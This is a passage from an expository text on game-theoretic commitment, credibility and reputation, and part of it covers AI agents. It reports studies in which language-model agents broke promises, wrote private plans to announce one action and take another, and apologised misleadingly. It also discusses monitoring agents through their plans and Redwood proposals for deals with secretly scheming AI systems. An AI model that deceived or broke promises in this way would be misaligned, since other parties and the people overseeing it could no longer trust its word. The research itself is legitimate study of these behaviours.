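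The check must include situations that the agent never reaches under its policy. Otherwise the agent can get stuck avoiding a good first step because its rule for the second step is bad, a trap that Berker and colleagues describe.

The check also works only if the agent remembers enough of what has happened. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. It gets 2 for choosing 1 both times, 1 for choosing 0 both times, and nothing for a mixture. Its current policy is to choose 0 both times. If it remembers its first choice, the policy fails the check because, after choosing 1, the agent would gain by choosing 1 again. Once that rule is corrected, choosing 1 at the start also increases its payoff. If the agent forgets its first choice, it has only one rule for the second. Changing either choice alone reduces its payoff from 1 to 0, so the policy passes the check even though changing both would give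 2.

Hammond and colleagues prove a version of the principle for diagrams in which all agents have sufficient recall. In these diagrams, a set of policies is subgame perfect exactly when no agent can gain in any subgame by changing its rule at a single decision.

The principle also fails under absentmindedness, which *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes as a special kind of imperfect recall. The earlier agent that faces three identical decisions and gets 10 for exiting at the third is an example. If its policy is always to exit, it gets 0. Continuing once and then following the policy also gets it 0, because it exits at the second decision. But it could average 1.83 by continuing with probability 20/27 at each decision.

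### Plans that an agent will abandon

An agent's plan can lack credibility in the same way a threat can. Suppose an agent values a payoff at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). It can choose a payoff of 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12.

| Seen from | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/13 ≈ 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

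On day 0, the agent plans to wait for the 15, but after day 7 it prefers the 10. This change is called time inconsistency because the agent has learned nothing new and both payoffs are what it expected.

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that when the weight on a payoff depends only on its delay, an agent can be sure of keeping to its plans only if every further day multiplies the weight by the same factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the 15 on day 12 is worth 0.81 times as much on day 10, or 12.15, which is more than the 10 available that day. On any earlier day, both values are smaller by the same proportion, so the agent still prefers the 15.

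AI agents that always look a fixed number of steps ahead can be time-inconsistent, because a payoff just beyond the agent's horizon counts for nothing now but counts in full one step later. For example, an agent that counts only the current step and the next may plan to take 1 at the next step instead of waiting another step for 5. When the next step comes, the 5 is within its horizon, so it waits after all. A myopic agent does not have this problem, because it makes no plans it could abandon.

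A policymaker can face the problem even if its goals never change. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in 1977, and one of their examples is building on a flood plain. A government does not want houses there and announces that it will not build flood defences. Suppose defences cost 3 and leaving the houses unprotected would cost 8. Once people have built houses, the government does best to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government pays 3, which it would have saved if they had believed its announcement.

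Kydland and Prescott make a similar argument about inflation. A central bank may promise low inflation so that people agree to modest wages, then allow higher inflation in order to increase employment. If people expect this, they demand higher wages from the start, and inflation ends up higher with no gain in employment. In both cases, the best plan at the start requires a later action that will no longer be best when the time comes.

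### Three ways to choose

Philosophers and economists distinguish three kinds of chooser by how they deal with their own future preferences. The difference shows if the agent above can also take 1 immediately on day 0. If it declines, it will choose on day 10 between 10 that day and 15 on day 12.

| Chooser | How it plans | What it gets | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks the plan it likes best now and assumes that it will follow it | 10 on day 10 | 0.91 |
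| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow | 1 on day 0 | 1 |
| Resolute | Picks the plan it likes best now and sticks to it | 15 on day 12 | 1.15 |

The naive chooser declines the 1 because it expects to wait for the 15, but on day 10 it takes the 10. Its advantages are that it needs no theory of its own future behaviour and always acts on its current preferences. But it does worst by its initial preferences, and others can exploit it. If it owns a claim to 10 on day 10, it will pay a small fee on day 0 to swap that claim for 15 on day 12, then pay another fee on day 10 to swap back.

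The sophisticated chooser foresees that it would take the 10 on day 10, so it takes the 1 immediately. It never has to abandon a plan, and it would refuse the first of the two swaps. This is backward induction with the agent's later self as the other player. The drawback is that it gives up the 15, which it prefers on day 0, only because it expects to take the 10 later. It would therefore pay for a commitment device that removed the option of taking the 10.

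The one-shot deviation principle fails for this chooser. On day 0, the agent gains nothing by declining the 1, because it would then take the 10 on day 10. On day 10, it gains nothing by waiting, judged by its preferences on that day. Yet judged by its preferences on day 0, declining the 1 and then waiting on day 10 would raise the value from 1 to 1.15. The proof assumes that a change that brings no gain when the agent makes it also brings no gain as part of a longer series. This is true only if the agent judges by the same standard throughout.

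The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The resolute chooser gets the outcome that all three choosers prefer on day 0, without outside help. The main objection is that on day 10 it has to take something it values at 5 when it could have 10, and having made a plan is not obviously a reason to do that. If it does want to keep to its plans for their own sake, the payoffs should have included that, and the agent was never time-inconsistent. A resolute agent also has to distinguish new information from a change of preference that it expected, because it should abandon its plan if it learns on day 9 that the 15 will never arrive.

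Standard game theory assumes sophisticated players. This is the cautious assumption to make when judging someone else's promise, because an outsider usually cannot tell whether an agent is resolute.

### When free announcements are believable

Game theorists call an announcement cheap talk if it costs nothing and does not bind the speaker. It can still be informative. In a 1996 survey, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discuss two properties that make an announced intention more believable:

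- **Self-committing:** if the listener believes the announcement, the speaker does best to carry it out.
- **Self-signalling:** the speaker wants the listener to believe the announcement only if it is true.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and one announces that it will keep left. If the other believes this and makes room, the first robot does best to keep left. The first robot would also have no reason to make the announcement if it planned to keep right.

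In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player believes. In chicken with simultaneous moves, "I will go straight" is self-committing, because a driver who expects the other to swerve does best to go straight. But it is not self-signalling, because a driver who plans to swerve would make the same announcement to get the other to swerve too, which would raise the first driver's payoff from −1 to 0.

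Even a believable announcement may have no effect, because there is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore speakers and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything informative. When the same agents meet repeatedly, concern for their reputation can give them a further reason to keep promises.

### Promises in a single round

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models keep their promises, using the same six games. With five players, the rules are:

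- **Diner's dilemma:** The players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Everyone gets 3 if all order cheaply and 2 if all order expensively, but ordering the expensive dish is always better for the individual.
- **Public goods:** Each player has 5 tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. A player gets back only 0.3 of each token it contributes.
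- **El Farol bar:** Going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0.
- **Volunteer's dilemma:** A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if someone volunteers and −5 if nobody does.
- **Tragedy of the commons:** Each player catches up to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 15, everyone gets nothing.
- **Weakest link:** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own.

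In the first two games, a promise to cooperate is not credible in a single round. In weakest link, a promise of full effort is much more credible. If everyone else makes full effort, the speaker does best by doing the same, and a player who plans to do less gains nothing by misleading the others.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a single round of these games, in groups of three to five. The researchers told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They covered every possible combination of announcements, asked five times for each, and used the most common answer. On average, the models broke their promise in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

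The researchers also sorted broken promises by who would gain if everyone else kept their word. Models broke their promises in 72.9% of the cases where they could benefit themselves without harming the group, and in 38.4% of those where they could benefit only at the group's expense. They did so in 27.7% of the cases where they could help the group by giving up some of their own payoff, and in 19.3% of those where breaking the promise would help neither.

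The overall rate is little evidence about honesty, because the researchers made up the promises and the prompt told each model to maximise its payoff. A player who follows that instruction breaks a promise whenever doing so raises its payoff. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a promise assigned to it would probably also break one of its own, but testing this requires letting models make their own promises.

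### Promises over ten rounds

The second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does this. Five agents play ten rounds, but their prompts do not include the number of rounds. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan of what it intends to do and what it will announce. The agents then make their announcements in turn and choose their actions after seeing all the announcements. Next, they see everyone's actions and payoffs and rate how much they trust each of the others. Each agent sees its own ratings again when it plans the next round.

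The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first and tenth rounds when all five were copies of the same model. Each figure is based on 100 announcements.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 90 → 92 | 100 → 21 | 96 → 98 |
| Public goods | 97 → 5 | 100 → 8 | 89 → 90 |
| El Farol bar | 46 → 43 | 39 → 27 | 100 → 99 |
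| Volunteer's dilemma | 10 → 33 | 60 → 58 | 98 → 70 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 86 → 71 | 95 → 41 | 31 → 7 |
| Weakest link | 57 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 10 |

Promise-breaking fell, held steady or rose depending on the game and the model. None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. The results from the weakest-link game fit the theory best. Claude always kept its promises in that game and earned the maximum of 5 in every round, and the other two models broke far fewer promises by the end.

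Agents sometimes broke fewer promises without cooperating more. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's rate of broken promises fell from 100% to 6% after a single round because it stopped announcing that it would order the cheap dish. Its average payoff stayed at about 2, the result when everyone orders the expensive dish. GPT became honest in the public goods game, but its payoff settled at about 5, the amount players get when nobody contributes. An agent gains nothing from a false promise once nobody believes it. Claude did become more cooperative in that game, as its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. Each player would get 7.50 if everyone contributed everything.

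Some broken promises harmed no one. Llama broke 98% of its promises in the diner's dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so all five agents got a payoff of about 3, the best result for the group. GPT announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but a study that counted only broken promises would rate the two behaviours the same.

Only GPT in the volunteer's dilemma showed a clear increase. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to others. If so, it did not learn to do this well, since any agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by volunteering, and GPT's average payoff was below 0 in nine of the ten rounds.

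Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the diner's dilemma. When one Llama agent played with four GPT agents and announced first, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted all ten rounds and was larger when Llama announced last, after hearing all the others. The researchers conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. But two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents averaged 4.38, 2.85 more than the GPT agents did, so the conclusion does not hold for every mixture.

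### Apologies

An apology after a broken agreement often implies a promise to do better. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow through. The researchers told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words and a reason from a fixed list. After seeing each other's answers, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The study covers four models and 8,640 games.

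GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. After apologising for defecting against a cooperator, GPT cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%. The copy that received the apology cooperated only 66% of the time for GPT and 46% for Gemini.

Claude Opus 4.8's apologies were also informative after it had defected against a cooperator. It then cooperated in 73% of cases if it had apologised and in 41% if it had not. Mistral Large 3's apologies were misleading. After both sides had defected, it cooperated in 49% of cases if it had apologised and in 94% if it had not. It also apologised very often when the other side had defected against it. In the 30 games where this happened and the models had no information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then defected.

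These figures do not show that apologising changed what the models did, because the models chose when to apologise. The models also had not made the choices they apologised for.

In a further experiment with 480 games, an apologising model could offer compensation by taking over some of the other side's penalty points. After one side had defected, compensated apologies from GPT and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not. An apology could be more credible when the apologiser gives something up, but here the sacrifice was only nominal, because the game ended after the next choice and the researchers did not carry the adjusted penalties forward.

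### What a model's written plans can show

In the ten-round study, the agents' private plans often showed in advance that they would break a promise. GPT broke 96.7% of its promises in the diner's dilemma, and in almost all of these cases it had planned a different action from the one it then announced. This was true of only 4.5% of its broken promises in the volunteer's dilemma. When it broke a promise there, it had mostly announced the action it planned and then did something else.

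A plan of this kind is good evidence that the agent was not simply reacting to the others' announcements, because it wrote the plan before hearing them. If plans predict actions this well, someone monitoring the agents can also use the plans as a warning.

They are weaker evidence about why the agent acted as it did. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The agent also saw its plan again before announcing and before acting, so the plan may have caused the behaviour and not just recorded an existing intention. Researchers could test this by replacing the plan and checking whether the action changes. Shi and colleagues accept that the text may not reflect the process that produces the model's choices, and they describe the premeditation they measure as self-reported.

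The absence of a deceptive plan in a model's explanation is even weaker evidence. In the one-round study, another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and rated how aware each model seemed of breaking its word. Most ratings were low, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. But the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, and a model can take its earlier promise into account without mentioning it.

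Stated reasons have the same weakness. In the apology study, models often gave "repair trust" as their reason after defecting against a cooperator. When Claude gave this reason and knew about the previous round, both sides cooperated next in about 74% of cases. For Mistral, the figure was about 23%, and both sides defected in about 49%.

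## How commitment changes the outcome, and what can stand in for it

An agent that can make its promises credible may get much more than one that cannot. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a small game between two players, Row and Column. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

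If both move at once, Row does best to play Top whatever Column does. Column expects this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If Row can instead commit to Bottom, and Column sees the commitment before choosing, Column does best to play Right and Row gets 2. Announcing Bottom without committing to it would not be credible, because Row would gain 1 by switching to Top.

Row can do even better by committing to a random mix. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best reply as long as p is at most one half. Row then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.5, Column is indifferent, and Row gets 2.5 if Column breaks the tie in Row's favour. Column's payoff falls to 0.5. Row has to commit to the mix before the coin toss. If Row tossed the coin first and showed Column the result, Row would get 1 after Top and 2 after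 Bottom, or 1.5 on average.

The most that a player can get by committing first is its Stackelberg payoff, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg:

V = max u(α, b), over every mix α and every reply b that is best for the follower against α

Here u is the leader's payoff, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. V is never lower than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium policy. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, V equals that payoff. V is easy to compute. For each possible reply, one finds the leader's best mix among those that make the reply optimal, then picks the best result. By contrast, nobody knows an efficient method that finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

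### Contracts and programs

A commitment device rules out some of an agent's later choices or attaches a penalty to them. Suppose Row signs a contract to pay a penalty of 1.5 if it plays Top. Top now gives Row −0.5 against Left and 1.5 against Right, so Bottom is better in both cases. Column plays Right, and Row gets 2 without paying the penalty.

Such a contract does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player commits to cooperating no matter what, the other defects. The commitment has to be conditional, as in "I will cooperate if you do", and one way to make it is with a computer program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code as input. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to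 its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2 each under the earlier payoffs. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

Programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs that ignore their input. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium.

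Comparing texts is also fragile, because an extra space is enough to cause defection. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes one alternative, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Caspar Oesterheld proposed another in 2018. His program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

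Nobody can read the billions of numbers that a language model's behaviour depends on like ordinary code, but models can write programs to act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Some of the programs were cooperative, some simply maximised payoffs and some were deceptive. Each player must also be sure that the program it read is the one that will run. The secure hardware that Schlegel and Sun propose for forgetful agents could help with this.

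### Agents that negotiate binding plans

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, propose a device that does not require agents to read each other's code. In their Markov commitment games, each step has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the joint plan.
3. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone rejects it, all agents choose freely.

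In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too. To help agents find the better equilibrium, Zhu and colleagues use a learning rule that accounts for how a proposal affects the others' willingness to accept. Agents trained this way learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. They rejected any plan that had them cooperate while the other agent defected. Agents trained separately with a standard method, without the device, learned to defect.

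Some agreements have to cover several steps. In another of their games, each player either gives way or insists. If only one gives way, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. No single round gives both players more than 0, but players who take turns giving way each average 0.5 per round. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns.

The method also worked in a public goods game with up to ten agents, who accepted more than 99% of the joint proposals. For this result, the researchers added a training penalty for proposals that left anyone worse off than they would be with no agreement. All these experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to use a commitment device, but the environment enforced agreements perfectly, and real agents would still need someone to provide such a device.

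### When others cannot see the commitment

A commitment changes the follower's behaviour only if the follower knows about it. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a slight error in observing the leader's move can eliminate the value of committing. Suppose Row moves first, but Column misreads the move 1% of the time. If Column is certain that Row plays Bottom, it will treat any sign of Top as a misreading and play Right anyway. Row would then do better to play Top. The only equilibrium without randomisation therefore has Row playing Top and getting 1. In another equilibrium, Row plays Top 1% of the time and gets about 1.99, so the error does not always eliminate the value of committing.

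Others may also be unable to tell how strong a commitment is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies borrowers who may default. If they do, a court gives their assets to the investor. An investor who is sure of repayment invests an amount equal to the interest rate, and the borrower's project produces twice the investment.

| Borrower's assets, known to the investor | Interest rate | Investment | Repayment | Borrower's gain |
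|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The borrower with more assets can credibly promise a higher rate because it has more to lose. But if the investor cannot see the assets, the poorer borrower could also promise 0.5. If the investor believed this promise, the poorer borrower would receive 0.5, produce 1, default and lose only 0.24, for a gain of 0.76. Li proves that when the investor cannot see the assets, both borrowers gain only 0.16, which is what the borrower with less commitment power would gain.

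The two borrowers cannot settle on a compromise in which both offer the same rate and only the richer one repays. The richer borrower could offer a slightly lower rate and, if the investor trusted this offer, would save more in interest than it lost from the smaller investment. A borrower who plans to default does not care about interest and would only lose from a smaller investment. The investor should therefore conclude that the lower offer comes from a borrower who will repay.

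The result assumes that investors reason this way about unexpected offers and that there is only one deal. Li notes that in earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment does affect the contract. Where the result applies, it suggests that disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. For example, if others can't see an AI agent's safeguards against breaking agreements, they may treat it like an agent that has none.

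### Reputation

An agent without a commitment device may be able to rely on its record. In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a difficulty with this idea, the chain-store paradox. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If it stays out, the chain gets 5 and the firm gets 1. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

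In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it would share the market, and the firm enters. By backward induction, the chain also shares in every earlier town, so every firm enters, even though fighting the first few entrants to deter the rest seems sensible. The chain gets 40 in total instead of the 100 it would get if it could commit to fighting.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt can resolve the paradox. Suppose the firms assign probability μ to the chain being a stubborn type that always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because sharing even once would reveal that it is not stubborn.

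A firm stays out if it thinks the probability of a fight is above 1/2. In the last town only a stubborn chain fights, so the firm stays out if μ is above 1/2. In the town before, an ordinary chain sometimes fights too, so a μ above 1/4 is enough to keep the firm out. With n towns left, the threshold is (1/2)ⁿ. If μ is 0.001, firms stay out until only nine towns are left, which means the first 11 of 20 firms stay out, or the first 991 of 1,000.

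Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised this result in 1989. Their model has one long-lived player and a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. The opponents think that there is a probability μ that the long-lived player always takes a particular action, the best single action to commit to. Suppose they reply to that action as it wants whenever they expect it with a probability above π. In any Nash equilibrium, the player's average discounted payoff per round is then at least

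δᵏV + (1 − δᵏ)w, where k = ln μ / ln π

Here V is the player's payoff from committing to that action, w is its worst possible payoff and δ is its discount factor. To see why, suppose the player takes the action every time. An opponent who does not give the desired reply must have expected the action with a probability of at most π. When the player then takes the action, the estimated probability that it is stubborn rises by a factor of at least 1/π. That probability starts at μ and cannot exceed 1, so opponents can withhold the desired reply at most k times.

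For the chain, k is about 10 when μ = 0.001 and π = 1/2. The chain's guaranteed average payoff is then 4.95 if δ is 0.999 and 4.52 if δ is 0.99. If δ is 0.9, the guarantee falls to 1.74, which is less than the 2 the chain would get by always sharing. Reputation is a good substitute for commitment only if the player is patient enough to accept lower payoffs while building it.

### Records that are short or misleading

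A reputation for a random mix is harder to build, because others have to estimate the mix from a limited number of actions. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) consider a follower who sees N past actions and chooses the best reply to their observed frequencies. They prove that in most non-zero-sum games where the best commitment is a random mix, even slight uncertainty from this estimation reduces the commitment's payoff. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) likewise finds that in almost all games, the best commitment is either a single action or unstable.

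In Conitzer's game, an even mix is exactly at the point where Column's best reply changes. Whenever Column happens to have seen more Top than Bottom, it plays Left, and Row gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. To avoid this, Muthukumar and Sahai move the mix slightly away from that point. The table shows Row's expected payoff if Column plays Right after a tie.

| Actions Column has seen | Row plays Top 50% of the time | Row plays Top less often |
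|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.21 (30% Top) |
| 100 | 1.58 | 2.37 (40% Top) |

With an even mix, Row gets less than the 2 it would get by always playing Bottom. With the safer mix, its payoff approaches 2.5 as Column sees more actions.

A record is also useful only if it describes the agent that will act next. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to get little trust by default, partly because their deployers can easily create and destroy them. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each round that a developer replaces an agent, and others can learn nothing about its successor from its record. The agent's discount factor can then be at most 0.95, even if it is perfectly patient, and the chain's guaranteed average would fall to 2.99.

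Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, which would make reputation systems possible. Without identifiers, a deployer could discard an agent with a bad record and start again under a new name. An identifier would also have to show when someone has edited the agent, since a new prompt or further training can change its policy. Copies with the same policy could build a shared record quickly, but one copy's broken promise would count against all of them.

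### Opponents that learn

Commitment may be unnecessary if the follower learns from experience. Regret compares what a learner earned with what it would have earned by always taking the same action, whichever turned out best. If uₜ(b) is what action b would have paid in round t and bₜ is the action the learner took, its regret per round is

(1/T) · [max_b Σ uₜ(b) − Σ uₜ(bₜ)]

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever its opponent does. Hartline (2026) explains several such algorithms in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. One of them, exponential weights, gives a higher probability to actions that would have given higher payoffs so far. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is at most about 0.02 per round.

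*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player can get almost its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner without making any promise. In every round, the player uses the strategy it would most want to commit to, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly best for the learner. Any other reply gives the learner a lower payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. In Conitzer's game, Row could play Top 49% of the time and get close to 2.49.

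Sometimes the player can do much better than its Stackelberg payoff. Deng and colleagues give this example, with the player's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg payoff is 0. If the player commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the player −2. If it plays Bottom less often, no reply gives it more than 0 on average. But suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and the learner always takes the action with the highest total so far:

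1. After 500 rounds, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The learner has been playing Left.
2. After five rounds of Bottom, Left has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to Right.
3. Middle now gains 1 per round, but it started so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The player gets 2 in each of about 495 rounds.

The player averages about 0.99 per round. The learner ends with a total of about 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than 0. Algorithms that mostly play whatever has earned the most so far, such as exponential weights, can be exploited in the same way. Hartline describes a case from 2018 in which a buyer uses such an algorithm and the seller can capture the buyer's entire gain from trade.

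A stricter standard, having no swap regret, protects the learner. Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it took the first. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned about 495 more. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round approaches zero, the other player's average payoff cannot stay above its Stackelberg payoff. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that, among no-regret learners, only those with no swap regret are safe from manipulation. The protection can take a long time to arrive, because the learner may keep making a mistake that barely lowers its own payoff but greatly raises the other player's.

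Steering a learner also takes knowledge and computation. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a player who does not know the learner's payoffs cannot always learn to steer it to the Stackelberg outcome. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) assumes that the player knows both the payoffs and the learning rule. Even then, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a near-optimal sequence of actions. This result covers exponential weights and many similar rules. Zero-sum games are easier, because playing the best reply to the learner's current mix is close to optimal.

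Learners can also manipulate the player trying to steer them. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that a learner can pretend to have different payoffs and punish the player for using its best commitment, while still having no regret.

The player's guarantee can fail when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the player gets less than its Stackelberg payoff. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that several learners can use algorithms that jointly protect them from manipulation.

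All these theorems concern learning rules with proven guarantees. A language model that adapts by reading notes on earlier rounds has no such guarantee, so it may be easier or harder to exploit.

### Whether AI systems will commit more reliably

Hammond and colleagues give several reasons to think AI agents could commit more reliably than people. An agent could commit to erasing private information, as in Schlegel and Sun's proposal. People could use agents to carry out promises with complicated conditions. Others could read an agent's code or run it on test cases to see what it would do.

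These advantages depend on devices that others can check, and current models often break ordinary promises. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked 525 promises to send money or products, which models made by email in simulated markets. The models kept 31.5% of the promises in emails that the researchers classed as neutral and 56.9% of those in emails classed as misaligned. All four models with enough data kept a larger share of their promises in the misaligned emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 83% of its promises in misaligned emails and 29% in neutral ones. The figures do not show whether models broke promises deliberately or forgot them, but their promises would be unreliable in either case.

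If AI agents gain the power to commit, they can use it to make threats. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee that paying will restore the victim's data. AI-controlled weapons could likewise make it easier to threaten force unless a victim meets complicated demands. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues had warned in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce.

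Commitments can also be too rigid. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters attacks by leaving little room to change course, so a false alarm could be disastrous. Human oversight does not always prevent mistakes. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

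Agents may also race to commit first. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 1 if the other driver has not yet committed. If both commit before seeing the other's choice, they crash and get −10 each. Suppose each driver thinks the other will commit with probability q, and that both will swerve if neither commits. Committing is worth (1 − q) − 10q and waiting is worth −q, so a driver who thinks q is below one tenth should commit. If both drivers think this, they both commit and crash. Keeping a human in control could prevent the crash, but it would also make the commitment less credible, which gives each side a reason to remove the human.

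Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the areas in which AI agents can make commitments, and studying ways for agents to renegotiate them fairly. They also favour reputation systems over commitment devices that anyone could use to make threats. An agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it has to accept the losses from doing so and avoid punishment afterwards. The commitment device in Zhu and colleagues' games binds nobody to a plan unless everyone accepts it, so an agent cannot use it to commit to a threat without the other agents' consent.

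### Promises that people make to AI systems

People may also want to make credible promises to AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering to pay AI systems that secretly work against their developers if they reveal this and cooperate. A system that could take over would probably refuse. A weaker one might accept, because it may not have a better option. In Transformer's article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says it doesn't matter whether such systems have inner experiences, as long as they respond to incentives.

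Once the system has revealed itself, the company has what it wanted and no longer gains by paying. A system that foresees this has no reason to accept the offer. The usual remedies are also hard to apply. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what AI systems see and remember. A system may therefore be unable to check whether a contract is genuine, whether the company kept earlier promises, or whether the offer is a test. If Li's argument applies here, an honest company would have to offer the same terms as the least trustworthy one until it could prove it was more trustworthy.

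Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules that would let models believe a company's honest offers. Another proposal is a trust that holds money for the AI system's benefit, ideally with legal recourse if the trustees betray its purpose. Both would restrict what people can do later, but the system would still need reliable evidence that the policy or the trust exists. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify in the near term. Such deals do not require the system to rely on a long-term promise, but they rule out rewards that people could deliver only much later.

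## Cooperation and punishment when the same agents meet again

Agents that will meet again may not need contracts, shared code or public records to trust each other, because each can respond later to what the other does now. Defecting is the dominant action in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But if the same two players keep playing, defecting today can change how the other player acts tomorrow, and the resulting loss can outweigh the immediate gain.

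### The grim trigger

As before, both players get 2 in a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A grim trigger is a policy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. If both players follow it, a player who keeps cooperating gets

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

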